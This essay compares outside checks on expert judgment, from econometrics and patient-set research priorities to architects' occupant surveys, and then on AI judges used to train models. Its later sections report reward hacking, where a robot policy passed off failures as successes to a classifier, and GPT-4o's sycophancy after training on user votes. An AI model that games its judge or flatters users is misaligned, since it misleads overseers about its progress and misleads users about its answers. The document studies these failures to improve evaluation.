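Economists can seldom repeat events such as recessions, so their reform focused on telling causes from coincidences. In 1983 Edward Leamer attacked the state of the field in "Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics" and proposed that economists show how much their results changed under different assumptions. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in "The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics", argue that most of the improvement came from better research designs rather than such checks.

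Suppose an economist wants to know whether small classes help children learn. Comparing small classes with large ones can be misleading, because richer schools may have smaller classes. But if a rule forces schools to split any class of more than 40, a year group of 40 stays in one class, while a year group of 41 is split into classes of 20 and 21. The families in the two groups are unlikely to differ much, so a difference in test scores probably comes from class size. A sceptic can challenge the comparison without trusting the economist's theory, for example by checking whether pushy parents moved their children to schools with year groups just over the limit.

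The method spread widely in research on labour, education, health, development, the environment and public finance, but it is harder to show that the results became more reliable. The 2026 replication project provides little support for Angrist and Pischke, who are leading advocates of the method. Economics and finance papers in its sample replicated between 42.5% and 49% of the time, in the same range as psychology papers. The sample included only 24 economics and finance papers, so the true rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower, and the figure doesn't separate papers with strong designs from the rest.

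Critics object that the approach has narrowed economics, because researchers look for a convenient rule or lottery and then ask whatever question it can answer. Financial crises are hard to study this way, because no rule exposes only half of a country to one. Consistent with this worry, Angrist and Pischke found in 2010 that such designs were still rare in macroeconomics and in the study of how firms compete, where clean comparisons are hard to find. But they thought both fields should use the designs more, and they rejected the charge that the movement had overreached.

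### Patients who rank the questions

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, tries to directly influence which questions researchers study. According to *Determining priorities for research to improve fundamental care on hospital wards*, when the health service began to set research priorities in the 1990s, it typically asked groups of experts, most of them academics. The Alliance instead brings patients, carers and clinicians together in a partnership, usually for one illness or type of care.

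*Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* describes how a partnership sets research priorities. A patient, carer, clinician or researcher can start one, and a steering group then runs it. A first survey collects questions that people want answered. The group searches the literature for existing answers, and a second survey ranks the questions that remain. Patients and professionals then meet in a workshop to agree on a top ten. Partnerships have to find their own money and can't take it from companies, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. That rule matters because companies mostly want to test their own drugs.

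The Alliance has supported more than 200 partnerships, but there is little evidence about whether funders follow the lists. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) noted that few studies had looked at this stage. They interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, and only one was a funder. Interviews like these can show how a list gets used or forgotten, but not what share of its questions received funding.

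Researchers clearly did follow one list written by doctors. In 2015 a network of children's emergency specialists in Britain and Ireland drew up research priorities without any patients or families. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) reports that the network's studies had addressed most of them by 2026 and changed national guidelines. The network ran the studies itself, so it had nobody to persuade. When British health departments chose research questions themselves, they could pay for the studies. A patients' top ten comes with no budget, so the people who draw it up have to persuade someone to act on it.

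### Ticket buyers and building users

A theatre that depends on ticket sales has to answer to its audience. Martindale credited the opera-going public with reversing the trend toward complexity in Italian music. The dealers who gradually took over from the Salon also needed customers who weren't painters.

But people buy tickets before they see the show, so the first week's sales mostly measure advertising and reputation. Later sales are a better measure of whether audiences liked the play, because by then people who saw it have talked to their friends.

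Audience scores have a related flaw as evidence that critics are out of touch. Suppose a tenth of the public loves horror films and would give a new one 8 out of 10, while everyone else would give it 4. If only the fans go, the audience score is 8, although the whole public would average 4.4. A critic who has to see everything and gives it 5 looks three points too harsh, but is only 0.6 points from the public's average. A fair comparison would need viewers who hadn't chosen the film.

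People who use a building often didn't choose it either. The obvious remedy is to ask them about it after they move in, which architects call post-occupancy evaluation. According to Jolliffe's *Architects, stop being shy*, the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) has been urging its members to do this since 1965, yet only 19% of British practices offer the service. RIBA's *Building Knowledge* found that chartered practices earned a negligible share of their income from it.

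A 2020 survey, reported in Archinect's *survey discovers few architecture firms seem to care what users think*, asked large architecture firms how often they evaluated their buildings this way.

| How often | Share of practices |
|---|---|
| Always | 4% |
| Frequently | 22% |
| Occasionally | 48% |
| Never | About 25% |

Some architects do similar work under other names, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. The usual excuse is cost, since the basic fee doesn't cover an evaluation. But CFN's *Going Beyond the Punchlist* points out that a simple survey of occupants can take only a few hours. Philip Watson, an architect quoted by Archinect, offered another explanation, that architects too often wanted to photograph a building before people and their clutter arrived, then move on to the next project.

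Post-occupancy evaluations can help architects find and fix problems. MacDonald's *Why better buildings need better post occupancy evaluation* describes an arts centre in Nottingham where evaluations uncovered problems that the architects then helped to solve. But examples chosen by supporters don't show how often this happens, and many evaluations are mainly about energy use. They also leave out passers-by, who have to look at the building but never go in. A firm could survey every occupant and still miss the disagreement over appearance that Brown and Gifford found.

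### What outside checks can destroy

The crowds who laughed at Manet in 1863 acted as an outside check, as did the physicists who had no use for group theory for a century. If either verdict had been binding, it would have ended work that later generations valued. The risk is greatest when a check requires quick approval from people who haven't had time to get used to the work. Von Neumann wanted mathematics to stay in touch with experience, but he is unlikely to have wanted every theorem to be put to use within three years.

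Outsiders follow fashions too. In O'Mahony's comparison, papers with more positive findings were cited more, among both registered reports and ordinary papers. A university that hired on citations would bring back some of the pressure that registered reports had removed. Funders can also take control of a check, as drug companies might have done if the Alliance had let them pay for partnerships, or rely on it too heavily, as Moult feared grant committees did with CASP.

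Some outside checks, however, protect unusual work. CASP is open to anyone, and a strange new method can win without first convincing established modellers that it is sensible, because a protein model needs only to match the experiment. Manet, by contrast, needed years of argument from critics and dealers to get a fair hearing. In fields where nobody can run such an experiment, it is probably safest to apply the outside check to only part of the funding and leave the rest to people with unusual ideas.

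### Which checks insiders can game

A good test can fail if the wrong people mark it. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The watchmaker John Harrison built a clock that did it, but the assessors had expected an astronomical solution and refused him the prize. According to O'Neill, Harrison had to petition the king and got his money in 1773, twelve years late. CASP guards against one version of this problem by barring assessors from competing in the parts they judge.

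The checks differ in what they leave for insiders to decide.

| Check | What gives the verdict | What insiders still control |
|---|---|---|
| CASP | An unpublished experiment | Which categories exist and which they enter |
| Registered reports | Data collected after acceptance | Which hypotheses they test |
| Replication | New data | What counts as success |
| Research design | A rule or lottery they didn't create | Which questions they ask and which results they report |
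| James Lind Alliance | Patients, carers and clinicians | Whether to do the research |
| Ticket sales | Buyers | Advertising |
| Occupant surveys | Occupants | Which buildings, which questions and whether to ask at all |

CASP and registered reports are the hardest to game, because people have to commit themselves before anyone knows the answer. But both mainly test whether a claim is true, so a psychologist can register a flawless study of a question that interests nobody. Checks that rely on asking people what they want are easier to steer or ignore. Metropolis' *Going Beyond the Punchlist* reports that 87% of respondents at a school of public health in Washington said the building reinforced a healthy lifestyle. The architects would welcome that result, but it doesn't show whether anyone likes being in the building.

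The two kinds can be combined. A city could fix the questions before construction starts, then choose finished buildings at random and pay someone other than the architect to question occupants and passers-by. For every building, the architect could put on public record beforehand how they expected people to answer, which would give them a reason to get better at predicting. In Brown and Gifford's study, experienced architects did very badly at that kind of prediction, but they were judging other people's buildings and had no reason to practise.

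## What keeps AI judges close to human preferences?

Developers can keep an AI judge from drifting by anchoring it to its own earlier verdicts, to checkable facts, or to human judgments. Yang and colleagues sort training rewards in much the same way, by the evidence behind them. A judge anchored to its earlier verdicts can stay consistently wrong. Checkable facts can establish whether a robot put a cup in a basket, but not whether a short story is good. People can judge the story, but they are slow and expensive, and their first reaction may change.

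### Agreement with last round's judge

To steady self-rewarding training, Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compared each round's judge with the one before it. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and both versions rank them. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 1 and average it over all prompts to get a consistency rate $C$, which in this case would be 0.8. The model then trains on

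$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{worst} \succ \text{best}).$$

With $C = 0.8$, the model learns that the best answer is probably, not certainly, better, so each update is gentler. With $C = 0.5$, it learns to treat the two answers as equally good.

The experiments applied this to two models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on science, common-sense and mathematics questions. For comparison, they also included training with an outside reward model that had some help from the correct answers.

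| Average accuracy | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 49.4% | 80.2% |
| After two rounds of plain self-rewarding | 40.1% | 80.7% |
| After two rounds with the consistency rate | 50.5% | 83.4% |
| After two rounds with the outside reward model | 59.4% | 82.1% |

The consistency rate prevented a collapse in the weaker model but improved it by only about one point, compared with ten points for the outside judge. The stronger model did slightly better with the consistency rate than with the outside judge.

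Consistency rose much more than accuracy. By the last round, $C$ was 0.92, compared with 0.46 under plain self-rewarding, yet the judge still picked the better of two answers at most 70% of the time. If a judge and its predecessor both always prefer the longer answer, $C$ is 1 and the mistake enters training at full strength. In the toy model of a drifting judge, the method makes each shift smaller but doesn't help the judge learn more from the audience.

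### A judge that the training can't see

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, let the loop's own judge guide the training but took away its power to decide what to keep. That decision went to a sealed judge, whose data and schedule the training process couldn't see. They tried it on software for driving and for robot arms, where each generation went as follows:

1. The researchers fix the test conditions before training starts, much as CASP fixes its targets before anyone submits a prediction.
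2. The loop trains a new version, using only its own judge.
3. The old and new versions both run under the same sealed conditions, and the researchers record the difference in score each time.
4. After each comparison, they update an interval for the average difference. They keep the new version if the whole interval is above zero. If the whole interval is below zero, or if the testing budget runs out first, they go back to the old one.

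Looking at the results after every comparison would spoil an ordinary 95% interval, because every look is another chance to be fooled. Huang and colleagues therefore used an interval $C_t$ that stays valid however often they look:

$$\Pr(\Delta \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average gain. The chance of keeping a version that is no better than the old one is then at most 5% per generation. On test data built to contain no gain, a more conventional interval that should have accepted 2.5% of candidates accepted 5.9%, while this one accepted none.

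The driving policy, which plans a path from camera images, had trained on 20,000 frames from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each generation, a learned critic picked the best of 20 proposed paths for each frame, and the policy trained on the picks. The true score is a rule-based driving score between 0 and 1. The critic estimated this score, while the sealed judge computed it on 16,685 frames from Boston, a city the policy never trained on.

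The gap between the judges is the gain that the loop reports minus the gain in Boston. It has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{reported gain} - \text{true gain on the loop's frames}}_{\text{judge error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{true gain on the loop's frames} - \text{gain in Boston}}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

In the first generation, the gap was +0.095 when the critic had retrained on its own labels and +0.045 when it had retrained on true scores. Judge error made up 0.070 of the larger gap, and the transfer gap made up the remaining 0.025 or so. The sealed judge rejected all 15 candidates it reviewed. When the critic that had retrained on its own labels made the decisions, it kept a version that drove worse in Boston in each of its three runs.

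Even a judge that made no errors would not have solved this if it saw only the loop's frames. In control runs that started from a fully trained model, scores rose by about 0.05 on those frames but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, and such a judge would have kept 8 of the 15 candidates. Most of the loss also appeared on unseen drives in the training cities, so it came mainly from the policy overfitting to particular frames and less from Boston's streets.

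Because a judge that rejects everything is easy to build, Huang and colleagues tested whether the sealed judge could recognise real improvements. On 76 pairs of driving policies whose difference was already known, it accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. They also built a loop that was likely to work, in which the policy copied expert drivers on fresh frames. Eleven first-step candidates improved, and the sealed judge accepted all of them, while the critic accepted one. But the sealed judge was less likely to accept later, smaller gains. Its loop rose from 0.638 to 0.674, while a loop judged on exact scores from its own frames reached 0.689.

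The robot-arm results are more favourable to ordinary judges. The practice and test conditions came from the same distribution, so nearly all of the gap was judge error. Over 45 generations, the sealed judge kept 12 new versions, which raised the success rate by an average of 14.7 points. The loop's own judge, a program that classifies attempts as successes or failures, kept 13, including one that was worse than its predecessor, and rejected three that were real improvements. But the final policies had improved by 18 points under the sealed judge and 21 under the classifier. In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures because the robot had learned to finish with the object held at the edge of the basket, which looked like success. In another run, the classifier retrained on examples that included no failures, and for three generations it could not recognise the next policy's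 failures.

The team also tested one published training step on a real road. The version with the higher simulated score drove further into a left-hand curve in all six blind comparisons, by 10.4 metres on average, but the safety driver had to stop every drive before the end of the curve. The simulated scores ranked the two versions correctly but were a poor guide to whether either could drive the route.

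For fiction or advice, the sealed judge would have to be a panel of readers, with new members each round. If the same readers decided every time, the loop would gradually select versions that suited them in particular, even if the model never saw their votes.

### Calibrating a judge once

A sealed judge selects which versions to keep but doesn't improve the scores the policy learns from. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) focuses on those scores. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

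Their judge has 26 billion parameters. It reads a mathematics problem and an answer, without the reference solution, and gives a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. The researchers average this over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it:

$$r = \sigma\big(a \log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big).$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ were fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then frozen. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. As long as $a$ is positive, this step never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it can correct a judge's overconfidence but not its wrong preferences.

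| Reward used to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training the policy with the frozen judge worked as well as training it with the answer key. The judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge's errors. The conditions were favourable, since the judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and training lasted 100 steps, well short of the several hundred after which majority-vote training collapsed. The researchers' company built the judge, and they trained with each reward only once. A more standard judge made from the same underlying model, with the same calibration, reached 75.5%, and the difference could be chance.

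The calibration also got worse when the problems changed. On training problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy ended at 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, though that difference could also be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two numbers on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which would require reliable labels from an outside source whenever the work changes.

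### Why a comparison with people expires

Laura Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), argues in four steps that this kind of expiry is inherent in how people use AI judges. Her field is information retrieval, which covers search engines and systems that look up documents before writing an answer.

First, researchers show that an AI judge ranks a set of existing systems much as people do. Developers then build the same judge into new systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. Human assessors confirm that this improves the systems. But unlike the systems in the original comparison, the new ones have been optimised for what the judge scores highly. Their high scores therefore partly reflect their access to the judge, and an inferior system can rank first.

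Dietz gives a deliberately silly example. Suppose researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic search formula. BM25 would then get a perfect score, and nobody would conclude that it was a perfect search engine.

She thinks the usual defences, such as panels of judges or varied prompts, fail for the same reason, since a developer can build those into a system too. She proposes collecting fresh human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle. She also wants human-written material that a model couldn't have guessed, such as a list of facts a good answer must contain, though she admits that such material is increasingly hard for people to write.

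Her paper bases its argument on other people's experiments and doesn't establish how quickly a comparison becomes outdated. In self-rewarding training, this probably happens very quickly, because the judge is part of the system from the first round.

*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely an AI judge agrees with human experts before and after recalibration. VeriFine, an NVIDIA system, trains a model to explain what it sees on the road and plan what to do. A small judge scores the explanations, using a rubric and what it has learned from a larger model's marks. On scenarios from the first round, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the experts' scores. On harder scenarios selected later, the same judge's correlation was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero with 218 scenarios. After recalibration,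 the correlation on the harder scenarios was 0.74, and the final judge's correlation on both sets together was 0.82.

The later scenarios were harder as well as newer, so the drop to 0.07 can't all be due to changes in the policy. Whatever the cause, anyone relying on the first comparison would have been badly misled.

### Sending people only the hard cases

VeriFine uses human experts sparingly. It brings them in when the policy stops improving on a fixed set of scenarios that people have checked, or when the judge's scores rise without matching progress on those scenarios. A software agent then picks cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where a mistake would matter most. The experts score these cases roughly, and the agent revises the rubric to fit their scores. When it can't get any closer to those scores, it returns the disputed cases to the experts, who can correct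 the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores.

The experts scored just over 600 scenarios for this purpose. Over three rounds, the policy's reasoning score from a separate, fixed evaluator rose from 60.6 to 67.3, then 70.6, then 71.6 out of 100. Revising the rubric also helped when the underlying model didn't change. When Claude Opus 5 applied the rubric, the correlation between its scores and the experts' rose from 0.67 to 0.85.

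Experts make mistakes, so letting them change their scores is sensible. But agreement can then rise either because the judge learned from the experts or because the experts gave in to the judge. Zhou and colleagues guarded against the second possibility by freezing the test scores and keeping them out of the revisions.

If people review only the cases a judge is unsure about, they never see its confident mistakes. Kohli's nine models sometimes unanimously contradicted the human majority, and a system that forwarded only cases where the models disagreed with each other would have missed all of those errors. A developer could reserve part of the experts' time, perhaps a fifth, for randomly chosen cases.

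### How many human labels a judge can save

Deciding whether a judge's preference is a bias to be removed requires knowing whether people share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this for length. In one collection of summaries, people, like the judge, gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best ones. The correction helped on another test, where people didn't share the preference.

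A better method uses a few human labels to correct many of the judge's. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People check another 200 and accept 70% of them, while the judge accepts 82% of the same 200. The judge is 12 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 68%. In general, with $N$ answers that only the judge has scored and $n$ that people have scored too, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j),$$

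where $s$ is the human verdict and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's, each 0 or 1.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. If the judge's verdicts are practically free and the researcher gives them the best possible weight, the number of human labels needed falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this factor can't exceed two, however many verdicts the judge gives.

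For example, suppose experts would accept about 90% of a model's answers and a developer wants to measure that share to within two percentage points.

| Correlation between judge and experts | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 864 |
| 0.5 | 648 |
| 0.71, the most that the theorem allows for a judge no better than the model | 432 |
| 0.9, possible only for a better judge | 164 |

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

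A judge's reported agreement rate is a poor guide to its usefulness here. If a model gets 90% of answers right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time but saves no labels. An uncorrected judge can also rank a worse model above a better one. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets those 80 and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because a model loses a mark each time it is right and the judge is wrong.

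A model that marks its own work usually falls under the theorem's limit, because the judge and the policy have the same abilities. A developer who wants to keep checking such a model against people's preferences should therefore expect to need at least half as many human labels as without a judge. The main exception is a judge that gets more time to think than the policy did, like the one in Zhou's experiment that solved problems itself before marking them. The theorem is about measuring a model, and training on the judge's scores raises further problems.

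### When people's approval misleads

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes probably contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

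In this case people's votes helped make the model sycophantic, and trials with a small number of users didn't reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' positive reactions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

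A panel voting on first impressions would probably have shown little disagreement between the new reward and the users. The gap that mattered was between what people liked at first and what they would endorse after a week, and the testers' disagreement with the users was a sign of better judgment. OpenAI responded by promising to block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some models early. This gives in-house testers more power to overrule users' quick votes. It should help as long as the testers can predict what users will come to think, which the experienced architects in Brown and Gifford's study could not do for buildings.

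People's standards may also change between surveys. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six ideas from an AI system and one written by people. The human-written idea was the same both times, though the researchers did not know this, and its average rating rose by 0.44 points.

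That rise could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average doesn't fully support the claim in the title. The evidence of inconsistency is stronger. Reliability between the two occasions was only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and an individual's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points before one could be confident that the person had changed their mind. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same.

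Even an uncertain shift in how generously people rate can erase an apparent improvement. Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After the team subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the second set scored 0.16 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Repeating a few old items in every survey takes little effort and helps developers tell whether the model has improved or the raters have become more generous.

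Using AI might change what people like. Zhang and colleagues point to research on recommender systems, where users' preferences shift as they adapt to what the system shows them. They also cite a 2025 paper by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot on how feedback between people and AI alters perceptual, emotional and social judgments. Neither is direct evidence about taste in prose or pictures. Such an effect would make drift harder to see, because a judge and its audience could come to agree without the judge having improved. Researchers could look for it by having heavy and light users of AI rate the same set of old texts every year. If only the heavy users moved toward the judge's preferences, the judge would be the more likely cause, though people who already share a model's taste may also use it more.

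### What developers report in 2026

Developers' technical reports describe how their judges work in more detail than how well those judges match people's preferences. Agnihotri and Kapoor summarise several of these reports. DeepSeek-V4's developers stopped using separate reward models that give a single score, and the policy now grades answers itself using rubrics. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric, then ranks the candidate answers through a tournament of paired comparisons. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of answers against rubrics.

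None of the three reports says whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and Kimi K2's developers list better handling of uncertainty as future work. NVIDIA's researchers published their judge's correlation with human experts after each round, including one of 0.07.
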